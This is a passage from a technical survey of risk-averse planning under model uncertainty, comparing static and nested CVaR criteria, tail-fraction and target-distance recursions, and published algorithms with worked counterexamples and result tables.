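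In the three-model example with a tail fraction of 0.05, the best target is 1. The agent has earned nothing when the warning arrives, so its distance from the target is still 1. The risky action falls short by 3 with probability 0.1, an expected shortfall of 0.3, while the safe action always falls short by 1. The agent therefore takes the risky action, as planned. It would switch to the safe action only if it chose a new target by applying the old tail fraction to its new posterior. The new target would be 0, which gives the safe action no shortfall and the risky one an expected shortfall of 0.2.

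A committed agent's attitude to risk also changes as it collects rewards, because its choice depends on the remaining distance to its target. Suppose that in the last step it can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. At a distance of 1, the sure reward meets the target and the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.5, so the agent takes the sure reward. At a distance of 3, the sure reward leaves a shortfall of 2 and the gamble has an expected shortfall of 1.5, so the agent gambles. The preference switches at a distance of 2. An agent that has already reached its target is indifferent between the two, and this indifference causes the waste in good branches.

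The agent has to search the whole range of targets $z$. For any one plan, the expression in the shortfall form has a single peak as $z$ varies, but the best plan changes with $z$, so the maximum over plans can have several peaks. In the three-model example, this maximum peaks at 0 when $z=0$, where the safe plan is best, then falls to about −0.22 before rising to its highest value, 0.4, at $z=1$, where the risky plan is best. An algorithm that started from a low target and raised it until the value stopped improving would stop at $z=0$ and wrongly choose the safe plan.

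Bäuerle and Ott also offer what they call a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR. A decision-maker can express caution by fixing the target instead of the tail fraction, and then faces the same kind of problem after each step, with an adjusted target. The plan is dynamically consistent with respect to a family of criteria that measure expected shortfall from the adjusted target. This family replaces the one with a constant tail fraction, which is still inconsistent, and has the same optimal plan at the start.

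Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) build on the same idea in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their "stock" is the distance with its sign reversed, so it starts at $-z$ and grows with every reward. For each pair of state and stock, their method computes the whole distribution of future returns, whereas Bäuerle and Ott compute one expected shortfall. The method can therefore also be used for goals such as keeping the return close to a set level. They used it to train a neural network to play the Atari game Pong, and could direct the same trained network toward different final scores by changing the initial stock. The Pong experiment did not test CVaR, but it suggests that a learned plan can use such a number in an environment too large for exact tables.

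The main drawback is that the extra number can vary widely, because rewards can push it far in either direction and discounting magnifies it at each step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, by Hau, Delage and colleagues, reports that researchers have generally considered such methods inefficient for this reason.

### Why the distance does not work for model-only CVaR

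Under the model-only criterion, the agent first averages over chance in each model and only then compares the result with the target. For a fixed target it should minimise

$$\sum_m b(m)\,\max\big(z-J(\pi,m),\,0\big),$$

whereas the recursion for the distance minimises the expected shortfall of the return itself. Take a single known model in which the return is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a target of 1. The mean return is 1, so the shortfall of the mean is 0. But half of the time the return falls short by 1, so the mean shortfall is 0.5. The mean shortfall is never smaller than the shortfall of the mean, and an agent that carried the distance would guard against chance that the model-only criterion tells it to ignore.

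No running total of the agent's own rewards can repair this. After a history $h$, the expected return of the whole plan in model $m$ is

$$J(\pi,m)=K_h(m)+P(h\mid m)\,J_h(\pi,m),$$

where $J_h$ is the expected reward still to come. The term $K_h(m)$ covers everything else: the rewards on the way to $h$, multiplied by the probability of $h$, and whatever the plan would have earned in all the histories that did not occur. The agent never experiences those histories, so it can know their contribution only from the plan itself. It would need one such number for every model, a memory much like the distribution over unvisited states that Carpentier and colleagues describe. With a reweighted prior, the agent also stores one number per model, but that number stays fixed.

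### The remaining tail fraction

The other augmentation records how much of the tail fraction is left. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, introduced it for known MDPs. If $y$ is the current fraction, the proposed recursion is

$$V(s,y)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the imagined adversary chooses factors between 0 and $1/y$ that average to one under $T$. Each factor also updates the fraction, by the rule that moved it from 0.05 to 0.5 in the three-model example. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover its range with a grid. Researchers also expected a single table of values to give the best plan for every initial tail fraction.

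Rigter and colleagues extended the recursion to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, with $T^+$ in place of $T$. They describe the result as a game in which the agent chooses an action, the adversary reweights the probabilities of the next state, and chance then draws the next state from them.

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), searches this game by repeated simulation. It builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches:

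1. At the agent's nodes, it picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which adds a bonus to actions that it has seldom tried. At the adversary's nodes it does the reverse and picks the reweighting with the lowest estimate after subtracting such a bonus.
2. The adversary has infinitely many reweightings to choose from, so each of its nodes starts with one and gains others slowly as the number of visits grows. To propose a new one, the algorithm fits a statistical model to the values of those already tried and looks for a reweighting that might hurt the agent more.
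3. At a chance node, it computes the posterior for that history and samples the next state from the reweighted probabilities.
4. At the end of a simulation, it updates the average return at every node along the path.

The search returns an action and the adversary's estimated best reply. After each real step, the agent searches again from the new state of the game, which includes the updated fraction, so replanning doesn't reset its level of caution. However, the algorithm has to compute a posterior at every chance node, which rules out complex priors. Ordinary Bayes-adaptive search avoids this by drawing one model at the start of each simulation.

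Rigter and colleagues tested the algorithm on two problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units and can bet up to 10 of them in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which averages 10/11 under its prior. In a driving problem, a car crosses a network of four types of road with unknown travel times and earns 80 for reaching its destination, minus the time taken. Each method ran for 2,000 episodes, each with a new model drawn from the prior. The table gives the average return in the worst 3 or 20 per cent of episodes. Every method except the last optimised for the tail fraction of the given column.

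| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Recursion solved on a grid of fractions | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow | too slow |
| Same recursion, using the average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient (gradual adjustment of a plan) | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Maximising expected return | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

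RA-BAMCP's clearest gain is in the worst fifth of drives, while policy gradient was slightly better in the worst 3 per cent. Caution lowered the average over all drives from 50.16 when maximising expected return to 38.33 with a fraction of 0.2 and 29.56 with a fraction of 0.03. In the second betting column, the standard errors are about 1, so the differences between the four cautious methods mean little. RA-BAMCP took between 18 and 79 seconds per episode of the betting game, while solving the recursion on a grid took more than two hours.

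The average model's failure in the first column shows why the agent has to track what it learns. If every round had an independent 10/11 chance of a win, three losses in a row would happen about once in 1,300 games. Under the actual prior they happen about once in 29, because a first loss is strong evidence that the odds are bad. A planner that uses the average model therefore bets when an agent concerned with the worst 3 per cent of games should not.

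### A counterexample to the recursion

Hau and colleagues (2023) proved that the recursion for the tail fraction can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid is. In their example, the tail fraction is 0.5 and a fair coin decides between two states. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, the return is 10.

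Only two plans matter. If the agent plays safe, the worst half of the outcomes are those in the first state, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and part of the return of 10, so CVaR is $(0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10)/0.5=-14$. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The next table shows how this happens. The adversary begins by choosing a weight for the first state, whose original probability is 0.5. With these numbers, the tail fraction in that state equals the weight.

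| Weight on the first state | Value if the agent plays safe | Value if the agent gambles | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest over all weights | 0 | −14 | 4 |

Under CVaR, the adversary responds to the agent's plan. It puts all the weight on the first state against the safe plan, and a weight of 0.4 on that state against the gamble. The agent can secure the better of the two column minima, which is 0. In the recursion, the agent acts after the tail fraction has moved, so it can infer the adversary's choice from the fraction. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, the agent sees a fraction of 1 and gambles, for a value of 40. If the weight is 0.4, the agent plays safe. The adversary's best choice is then a weight of 0.6, which leaves the agent with 4. But a real agent cannot react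 this way, because nothing it observes depends on the imagined adversary's choice.

The recursion replaces a max-min over plans and weights with a min-max, which is never smaller and can be larger. This exchange was harmless for model-only CVaR because the agent could randomise between plans, but randomising never helps under total-return CVaR. Here, the mixed plan that gambles with probability 0.1 has a CVaR of −1.4, because the adversary can distort the lottery between plans as well as the weights on the two states. The mixed plan would secure 4 if the adversary had to set those weights without knowing the lottery's outcome.

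The error can affect the plan as well as its reported value. At a fraction of 0.6, the safe action and the gamble are both worth 0 in the first state, so the recursion ranks them equally. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, it ends up with a CVaR of −14 instead of the 4 it expected.

The recursion gives the correct CVaR for any fixed plan that does not depend on the fraction. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier work missed the problem. A related recursion for entropic value-at-risk, a coherent risk measure built from exponentials, can overstate the value even of a fixed plan.

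According to Hau and colleagues, Rigter and colleagues were among those who relied on the recursion, and they extended it to the Bayesian setting without proof. The counterexample applies directly to their work, since an MDP with known probabilities is a Bayes-adaptive MDP whose prior contains a single model. Their interpretation of a given plan's CVaR, in which an adversary distorts both the prior and the transitions, is unaffected. But their claim that the game's value equals the best achievable CVaR is false in general. The game's value is only an upper bound on that CVaR, and even a perfect search could return a plan that isn't the best one. The returns in their experiments remain valid because they come from running the plans. However, they call the betting results near-optimal by comparing them with the same recursion solved on a grid, which may itself miss the optimum.

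The recursion sometimes gives the correct value. In the three-model example it correctly gives 0.4, because the adversary's best reply to the risky plan also keeps the safe plan below that value. Even when the recursion's value is too high, it is an upper limit on the CVaR of every plan, so if a plan's actual CVaR is close to it, no other plan can be much better.

### When the recorded fraction contradicts the plan

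Godbout and Durand explain the error through what they call the CVaR evaluation gap. For a rule that prescribes an action for every combination of state and tail fraction, the gap is the value the recursion gives the rule minus the actual CVaR of the resulting plan. The gap is never negative, so the recursion can overvalue a rule but not undervalue it.

To check a rule, one tests whether a sequence of tail fractions could have produced any of the adversary's most damaging reweightings of complete histories. Three conditions must hold. First, the fraction at the end of each history must equal the initial fraction times the total factor the adversary applied to that history. Second, the adversary's factors must average to one at every step. Third, the action in each history must be the one the rule prescribes at the recorded fraction. The gap is zero exactly when at least one of the most damaging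 reweightings satisfies all three conditions.

In Hau and colleagues' example, suppose the agent plays safe in the first state at fractions up to 0.6 and gambles above that. The adversary's best move in the recursion leads to a fraction of 0.6, so the agent plays safe. The most damaging reweighting of that plan puts all the weight on the first state, which requires a fraction of 1 there, but at 1 the agent gambles. No sequence of fractions fits, and the gap is 4. A plan that ignores the fraction automatically meets the last condition, so the recursion evaluates it correctly.

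Godbout and Durand also show that sometimes no single rule is optimal for every initial tail fraction. In their example, a decision process has one state with three actions. The best action is the most cautious one for initial fractions below 0.375, an intermediate one up to 0.6875, and the boldest one above that. When the agent starts from 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and follows the best plan for that start, its fraction on reaching this state is always 0.5. A rule based on the state and the fraction would therefore have to prescribe three different actions for the same input. A better algorithm would not help, because the fraction does not distinguish the three cases.

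Their practical advice is to train a separate plan for each level of risk, and they describe methods that track the running return as limited to one level at a time. However, only the choice of starting target depends on the level, and the same table works for all of them. The recursion for $W$ does not contain $\alpha$, so once the agent has solved it for all distances, it can find the best plan for any tail fraction by choosing the right starting target. Tracking the distance therefore gives researchers the single table they had hoped to get by tracking the tail fraction, though it covers a wider range of values.

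### Why the percentile version survives

For the percentile value of the total return, Hau and colleagues prove that a recursion on the tail fraction is correct. The fraction is again a permitted failure rate. The agent can divide it among the branches in any way that keeps the average at or below $\alpha$, and do as well as possible in each:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_{\alpha_h}\;\min_h\;\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_h}(G\mid h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_h P(h)\,\alpha_h\le\alpha .$$

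Under the percentile criterion, the agent divides the fraction between the branches, whereas under CVaR the adversary does. The agent also chooses the plan, so both choices are maximisations and their order does not affect the result. In the three-model example, the agent can set failure rates of 0 after "clear" and 0.5 after a warning. It can then guarantee 2 in the first branch and 1 in the second, so the percentile value of its plan is the lower of these, 1.

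If the percentile is instead defined as the lowest value with cumulative probability of at least $\alpha$, the average failure rate must be strictly below $\alpha$. Hau and colleagues found that an earlier method for this version allowed the rate to equal $\alpha$, which can give a wrong value.

Adding the distance to a target to the state also works for the percentile criterion. For each target $z$, the agent finds the plan with the highest probability of reaching $z$, and it searches for the highest $z$ that it can reach with probability $1-\alpha$. This search is easier than the one for CVaR because the highest probability of reaching $z$ never increases as $z$ rises, so the agent can use bisection.

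Neither method extends to the model-only percentile, because counting failures in separate branches doesn't show whether a model's mean return meets the target. A known model that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability has a mean of 1, so it meets a target of 1 under this criterion even though half of its histories fall short.

### Making the recursion the criterion

One response to the counterexample is to keep the recursion and change the objective. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs and Uncertainty Quantifications for Robust MDPs*, a 2025 conference abstract, proposes a criterion whose best value is by definition the value of the recursion. Feinberg and Ding (2026), in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, give the full theory. They work with costs, which are converted to returns below.

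Feinberg and Ding start from the same game between an agent and an adversary, which they call Nature. They show that the static CVaR of a deterministic plan is the worst expected return that Nature can impose on an agent who follows it. Nature may have to know what the agent will do later to achieve this. In Hau and colleagues' example, Nature should put all the weight on the first state only if the agent will play safe there. Feinberg and Ding find it more natural for Nature to play a strategy that is optimal in the game as a whole, which does not require foreknowledge. The dynamically augmented CVaR of a plan is its lowest expected return against such strategies. Since Nature has fewer options, this value is never below the static CVaR.

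The new criterion is time consistent because the value at each step depends only on the state and the current fraction. A nested CVaR is also time consistent, but it uses the same fraction at every step, whereas here the fraction changes with the agent's gains and losses.

To follow an optimal plan, the agent has to know roughly where the fraction is, but it can't see Nature's moves. Feinberg and Ding's algorithm infers the fraction from the rewards. It starts with $u$, the slope of $y\,V(s,y)$ at the initial fraction, and replaces $u$ with $(u-r)/\gamma$ after each reward $r$. It then looks for the fraction at which the corresponding curve for the next state has this new slope. If a whole interval of fractions fits, the agent can use any point inside it, because they all have the same optimal actions. Bäuerle and Ott update the distance to the target in the same way. The two updates match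 because the slope of $y\,\mathrm{CVaR}_y$ is the percentile value at $y$, which is also the best target in the shortfall form.

Dynamically augmented CVaR, which the abstract calls more natural than static CVaR, can give two plans the same value even when their static CVaRs differ. In Hau and colleagues' example, Nature's only optimal opening is a weight of 0.6, and against it both plans are worth 4. Yet one plan never loses anything and the other loses 50 with probability 0.2, so their static CVaRs are 0 and −14. Someone who adopted CVaR to limit the average of the worst half of outcomes would not want to treat these plans as equal. The new criterion is easier to compute and free of reversals, but its value for a plan is no longer the average of any fixed share of the plan's outcomes.

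### What each method has to store

All of these methods use the physical state and the model posterior, or the history that determines it. They differ in what else the agent must keep track of.

| Method | Criterion | Additional memory | Correct for that criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over states (Carpentier and colleagues) | Expected cost with a limit on the probability of failure | A whole probability distribution | Yes, but usually too large to compute |
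| Distance to a target | Total-return CVaR or percentile | One number with no fixed range | Yes, with the best initial target |
| Remaining tail fraction | Total-return CVaR | One number between 0 and 1 | Not always; can overstate the value |
| Remaining tail fraction | Total-return percentile | One number between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Inferred tail fraction (Feinberg and Ding) | Dynamically augmented CVaR | One number, the slope | Yes |

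The tail fraction has less of an advantage when the agent's environment is unknown. Its bounded range makes a table practical in a known MDP with few states, but in a Bayes-adaptive MDP there are too many possible histories for a complete table in all but the smallest problems. A planner that searches a tree of histories can compute the distance from the rewards along each path. Using the distance, it has only one player to optimise for and no continuous set of reweightings to explore. It must still scan over initial targets, each of which may need its own search.

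An agent that stores the distance can also replan at any time without abandoning its first plan, if the new search minimises expected shortfall from the current distance.

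## Applying the risk measure anew at every step

An agent can avoid the reversal by adopting a nested criterion, which reapplies the risk measure at every step, instead of protecting its first plan. Lin and colleagues built such a criterion for an agent with a posterior over models, and they call the resulting decision problem a Bayesian risk MDP.

### A recursion on the state and the posterior

Within each step the criterion is model-only. Converted from costs to returns, the best value from state $s$ with posterior $b$ is

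$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\;\rho_{m\sim b}\Big(\sum_{s'}T_m(s,a,s')\big[R(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',b')\big]\Big),$$

where $b'$ is the posterior after the move to $s'$, and the value after the last step is 0. If $\rho$ is the expectation, this is the ordinary recursion for a Bayes-adaptive MDP. If $\rho$ is CVaR, it describes a game in which the imagined adversary moves at every step. The adversary replaces $b$ by some $q$ with $q(m)\le b(m)/\alpha$, and the next state then comes from a model drawn from $q$. But $b'$ is an update of $b$ and not of $q$, so the adversary's distortion lasts for one step only. At the next step the adversary starts again from the agent's honest posterior, with the full limit of $1/\alpha$. With a reweighted prior, by contrast, the adversary moves once and its factors stay in force.

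Nested risk measures are time consistent because the recursion defines the criterion used at each later step. As with other monotone, recursive criteria, an agent that works backwards and picks the best action for every state and posterior finds a plan that is optimal at the start and after every observation. This consistency holds only for the nested criteria. No recursion of this kind reproduces static CVaR, so the nested plan may be suboptimal under static CVaR.

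In the three-model example, with a tail fraction of 0.05, the nested agent first evaluates the choice after a warning. The risky action is worth −2 there and the safe one 0, so it plans the safe action. After "clear" the value is 2. At the start, the value is therefore 2 in model A and 0 in models B and C. The worst 5 per cent lies within B and C, so the plan is worth 0. When the warning comes, the agent takes the safe action as planned.

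With one decision left, a nested agent and a re-planning agent apply the same formula to the same posterior, so they act alike here. The only difference is that the nested agent knows in advance what it will do. Its static CVaR is 0.4 worse than the best achievable.

The nested value of the risky plan is −2 because the adversary's factors multiply across the two steps and make C certain, as they did with the rectangular set of distributions.

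### How caution compounds

Over $T$ steps, the adversary's per-step limits multiply to $\alpha^{-T}$. With a tail fraction of $\alpha = 0.05$, the combined limit is 20 for one step, 400 for two and 8,000 for three.

Gagne and Dayan extend their two-stage problem to show how large this effect can become. Going left in the first state now ends the episode with a certain return of −4. Going right still returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the second state. From there, whatever the agent does, it has a one in ten chance of reaching a third state, then a one in ten chance of reaching a fourth, and finally a one in ten chance of a return of −5. In all other cases the added states return 0. The probability of losing 5 is therefore 0.001 from the second state and 0.0001 from the start.

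For a nested agent with a tail fraction of 0.1, each of these unlikely events exactly fills the tail. The fourth, third and second states are therefore all worth −5, and so is the plan of going right. The agent goes left, accepting a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. Going right in both states would have a static CVaR of −0.005 at the same tail fraction.

The probabilities in this example are known, so a Bayesian risk MDP would average over them and go right. The same problem arises again when the events depend on unknown facts about the environment. Suppose the agent considers five models, each of which determines how far down the chain the agent will get. The model that leads to the loss has a prior probability of 0.0001. The adversary multiplies this probability by 10 with each move, so after four moves it is 1.

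The same authors ran a less extreme comparison in a simulated grid. An agent earns 3 for reaching a goal on one side and loses 2 if it quits on the other side. Every move may knock it a row closer to a lava pit, where it loses 15, and moves toward the goal are twice as likely to do so. At a tail fraction of 0.18, an agent committed to the static plan heads for the goal from every square, while the nested agent quits at once. For much smaller or larger fractions, the agents behave more alike.

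The nested value also depends on how the agent divides time into steps. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider a chain of four stages, each of which returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. There is nothing to decide. Static CVaR rises with the number of stages, because a long run of losses is improbable, but for tail fractions below 0.2 the nested value falls. With a fraction of 0.15, for instance, one stage is worth −0.33. The value of all four then depends on how often the agent applies the measure:

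| Application of CVaR, tail fraction 0.15 | Value of the four stages |
|---|---|
| Once, to the total | 1.25 |
| After every two stages | −0.27 |
| After every stage | −1.33 |

The three rows describe the same returns with the same probabilities. As an example with model uncertainty, we can imagine four machines, each of which may have a hidden fault that the agent discovers by using the machine. An engineer who models the work in weeks will then get a different answer from one who models it in days, unless they adjust the tail fraction. Gagne and Dayan suggest that people might similarly become extremely cautious by breaking a prospect into many small stages and judging each one unfavourably.

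A free observation can also lower the nested value. If the agent in the three-model example had to choose before seeing whether there was a warning, all the uncertainty would resolve in one step and the risky action would be worth 0.4. With the warning, the best value it can get is 0. A nested agent would therefore give up as much as 0.4 in value to have the warning withheld until it has acted. This preference is consistent but hard to defend to anyone who expected information to be harmless.

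The final number is also hard to explain. A nested CVaR over three steps is a tail average of tail averages of tail averages and, unlike a static CVaR, does not correspond to a fixed share of cases. Iancu and colleagues say that composed risk measures are hard to explain in general, even when every step uses the same measure. Managers they spoke to suspected that such measures would be too conservative. Nesting a percentile, for example, means taking extreme quantiles of extreme quantiles.

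### When nesting is less cautious

The managers' suspicion is often right, but not always. In one example, an agent faces two equally probable models. At each step, an event occurs with probability 0.9 in the bad model and 0.1 in the good model. The agent observes the first step without any loss, then loses 1 if the event occurs in the second step. It has no choices to make, and its tail fraction is 0.5.

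Under model-only static CVaR, the expected return is −0.9 in the bad model and −0.1 in the good one. The bad model makes up the worst half of the probability, so the value is −0.9. The nested calculation starts after the free observation. If the event occurred, the posterior probability of the bad model is 0.9, so the worst half lies entirely in that model and the value is −0.9. If it did not occur, the posterior probability of the bad model is only 0.1, so the worst half consists of 0.1 from the bad model and 0.4 from the good one, and the value is $(0.1\times(-0.9)+0.4\times(-0.1))/0.5=-0.26$. At the start, the adversary again puts all the weight on the bad model, which gives $0.9\times(-0.9)+0.1\times(-0.26)=-0.836$, so the nested criterion is less cautious than the static one.

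The reason is that the nested adversary chooses again at every step, while a static adversary that has chosen the bad model keeps it whatever the agent observes. After a reassuring observation, the nested adversary has to start from a posterior probability of 0.1 on the bad model and can at most double that probability, to 0.2.

This conflicts with what Lin and colleagues appear to prove. They derive an inequality, stated in costs, in which the nested criterion's total is at least as high as the static criterion's. (The next sentence in their paper claims the reverse, that the static measure always gives the higher cost, and presents this as a benefit of nesting.) The inequality is correct for the benchmark in their derivation, but that benchmark draws the second step's cost from the agent's updated forecast and not from the model that produced the first observation. In the example, the updated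 forecast of a cost is 0.82 after an event and 0.18 otherwise.

| Criterion | Second step, after an event | Second step, after no event | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, one fixed model | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Nested CVaR | −0.9 | −0.26 | −0.836 |
| Lin and colleagues' benchmark | −0.82 | −0.18 | −0.756 |

The entries in the two middle columns are the relevant ones once the adversary has chosen the bad model. Nesting is more cautious than the benchmark, as the inequality requires, but less cautious than static CVaR with a fixed model, the criterion a planner normally has in mind when the model is unknown but does not change.

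The effect does not require learning. The earlier path, with a 5 per cent chance of death at every step, shows this if it has three steps and a reward of 1, and the measures are applied to the total return. With a tail fraction of 0.1, Gagne and Dayan find that nesting inflates the chance of death to 0.5 at each step, so the nested value is $0.5^3=0.125$. The true chance of dying somewhere along the path is about 0.143, which is more than the tail fraction, so static CVaR is 0. The nested value is higher because the nested adversary has already halved the weight on survival by the second step, and its factor of 10 then applies only to the remaining weight.

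Iancu and colleagues give an example in which the two measures disagree in both directions. The agent observes one of four equally likely results, each followed by four equally likely outcomes. With their free parameter set to 1 and costs converted to returns, every outcome is a gain or a loss of 1. The tail fraction is 0.75.

| Gamble | Gains among the four outcomes, after results 1 to 4 | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
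|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 2, 2 | −1 | −0.78 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 4 | −0.5 | −1 |

Nesting makes the evaluation of X less cautious and that of Y more cautious. It also ranks X above Y, although the prizes are the same and X wins in 4 cases out of 16, while Y wins in 7. The preference for X therefore comes entirely from the order in which the agent learns things. This seems to me a more serious problem than excessive caution, which a planner can correct by choosing a larger tail fraction.

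### How closely a nested measure can follow a static one

A planner may still want a nested measure that approximates a familiar static one. Iancu and colleagues work out how close the approximation can be for measures of the total outcome, assuming every outcome is a loss or zero so that ratios make sense.

With two steps and tail fractions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the nested measure is never more cautious than static CVaR at $\alpha$ if and only if $\alpha_1\alpha_2\ge\alpha$. Otherwise it can overstate a loss, relative to the static measure, by a factor of up to $\alpha/(\alpha_1\alpha_2)$. If the planner uses $\alpha$ at both steps, this factor is $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.05$, that is 20, and using the same fraction at three steps raises it to 400.

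A better choice for two steps is $\sqrt\alpha$ at each. With ten equally likely results at each step and $\alpha=0.05$, this is a fraction of about 0.22 per step. The nested measure then never exceeds the static loss, and the static loss is at most 2.24 times the nested one. If the nested measure must instead never understate the static loss, the factor rises to 5 in the same setting. Iancu and colleagues report that nested measures that never exceed the static loss always give the tighter approximation in two-step problems, although they take more computation when there are many steps. For broader classes of risk measure, even computing the factors is NP-hard.

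They also identify the least cautious consistent and coherent measure that never understates the static loss. It comes from making the set of distributions behind CVaR rectangular, and its tail fraction after a history of probability $P(h)$ is

$$\frac{P(h)-(1-\alpha)}{P(h)}\quad\text{if } P(h)>1-\alpha,\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a history of probability 0.98 leaves a fraction of about 0.03, and any history of probability 0.95 or less requires the agent to use the worst case from then on. A single informative observation is usually enough to reach that point, so in practice a consistent measure that is safe by the static standard is close to the worst-case criterion.

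Varying the fractions by step can help in a particular problem. In the three-model example, a fraction of 0.1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second gives the risky plan a nested value of 0.4, the same as static CVaR, and the agent takes the risk. Two equal fractions of 0.22 again have a product of 0.05, as this pair does, but they give the risky action a value of −0.34 after a warning, so the agent chooses the safe action. The first pair works because a warning has a probability of 0.1, and it would be wrong for a problem with a different probability.

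### Solving a Bayesian risk MDP

The posterior can take infinitely many values, so the recursion needs an approximation even in small problems. Lin and colleagues first solve it on a grid of posteriors, a method they call exact, and then propose a faster one that uses the shortfall form of CVaR. Once the agent has fixed a target for every step, CVaR becomes an expectation, and the value of a continuation is the posterior average of a list with one number per model. The agent chooses the best of several such lists. But the number of lists grows very quickly, since with $n$ possible observations and $|A|$ actions, $k$ lists at the next step produce $|A|k^n$ candidates at the current one.

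The fast algorithm keeps only one list per action:

1. Start with a target for each step.
2. Working backwards, compute the list for each action. For each model, use the next action that looks best in that model on average over the coming observations.
3. Adjust the targets by gradient descent and repeat. In the experiments this took 100 rounds.

The search over targets is well behaved if costs and transitions satisfy a convexity condition. Lin and colleagues also state a theorem that the resulting cost is never below the true optimum of the nested problem. That can't be right in general, because step 2 lets the agent choose its next action separately for each model, which would require knowing the model. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. The agent sees one toss, then predicts the next, at a cost of 1 if it is wrong. With a tail fraction of 0.6, the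 exact nested cost is 0.53, but the approximation gives 0.4, the cost for an agent that knows which way the coin is biased. The recursion on the remaining tail fraction had a similar flaw, because it let the agent respond to a move it could not see. In the betting problem below, however, the approximate cost is slightly above the exact one.

In that problem, a gambler bets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 units in each of six rounds. A win pays twice the stake and a loss forfeits it. The gambler considers six possible probabilities of winning, from 0.1 to 0.9, and starts with a record of ten past bets. In the second problem, a warehouse manager with room for 15 items orders stock for six periods. Each unsold item costs 4 per period and each unit of unmet demand costs 6. Demand averages 12, but the manager considers seven possible averages between 4 and 16. Lin and colleagues repeated both experiments with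 100 independent sets of records and measured how each plan performed in the true model. The table gives the mean, with the variance across the 100 sets in brackets.

| Method | Betting return, true chance 0.45 | Betting return, true chance 0.55 | Inventory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR, fraction 0.6, grid | 8.82 (9.92) | 17.83 (8.24) | 81.63 (5.15) |
| Nested CVaR, fraction 0.6, fast algorithm | 8.26 (11.42) | 17.16 (6.50) | 83.55 (12.82) |
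| Single best estimate of the model | 6.30 (26.46) | 17.95 (34.22) | 84.44 (54.17) |
| Nested worst case, grid | 2.38 (7.02) | 4.25 (4.49) | 83.25 (3.46) |
| Distributionally robust plan | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.77 (0) |

The fast algorithm took 5 seconds instead of 66 for betting and under 4 minutes instead of 49 minutes for inventory. Results from nested CVaR varied much less between data sets than results from planning with a single estimate, and their mean was little or no lower. With 100 past bets instead of ten, nested CVaR no longer had a higher mean. At a true chance of 0.45, the mean was 9.45 with the single estimate and 9.26 with nested CVaR.

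It is less clear that nesting caused the better result. Betting 5 units in all six rounds earns 10.5 on average when the true chance is 0.45. The gambler with a single estimate did this in 60 of the 100 data sets. In the other 40 the record looked so bad that it never bet, which gives the mean of 6.30. The nested gambler also began by not betting in those 40 cases, but it updated its posterior as it observed the rounds and started to bet. A gambler that maximised expected return with the same posterior would have learned too, but the comparison does not include one. It also does not include a static CVaR agent, so the experiments do not test whether consistency has any benefit.

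The worst-case row is puzzling because a true worst-case gambler would never bet and would earn 0. No sequence of wins can rule out a winning chance of 0.1, at which every bet loses on average. Lin and colleagues say the result differs from that of the distributionally robust plan because the nested form adapts to new data. The grid is a more likely cause, since its steps of 0.1 can round a small probability down to zero and so eliminate a model that is still possible.

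### Later versions

*Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2025) extends the method to infinite-horizon discounted problems. The recursion then has a unique solution, and some optimal plan depends only on the state and the posterior. Lin and Zhou look for this plan by optimising over a finite set of posteriors, which initially contains the prior and the posteriors that put all probability on one model. They treat any other posterior as a weighted average of those in the set. The program has two levels because it needs a CVaR target for every state and posterior. It also involves differences of convex functions, for which standard solvers exist.

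Unlike the 2022 algorithm, this one bounds how far its plan can be from the optimum. Solving the simplified program gives a value at least as good as the optimum, and evaluating the resulting plan gives a value no better than the optimum. If the gap between these values is too large, the algorithm adds posteriors that the plan can reach and that are far from the existing set, then solves the program again.

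Their test uses a route-planning problem with 200 sets of ten observations. Unlike the earlier experiments, it includes a comparison with an agent that learns and maximises expected return.

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst 5% of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, with learning | 70.06 | 85.72 |
| Nested CVaR, fraction 0.2 | 66.02 | 79.97 |
| Nested CVaR, fraction 0.05 | 67.51 | 75.67 |
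| Distributionally robust plan | 79.43 | 81.64 |
| Single best estimate | 82.59 | 94.10 |

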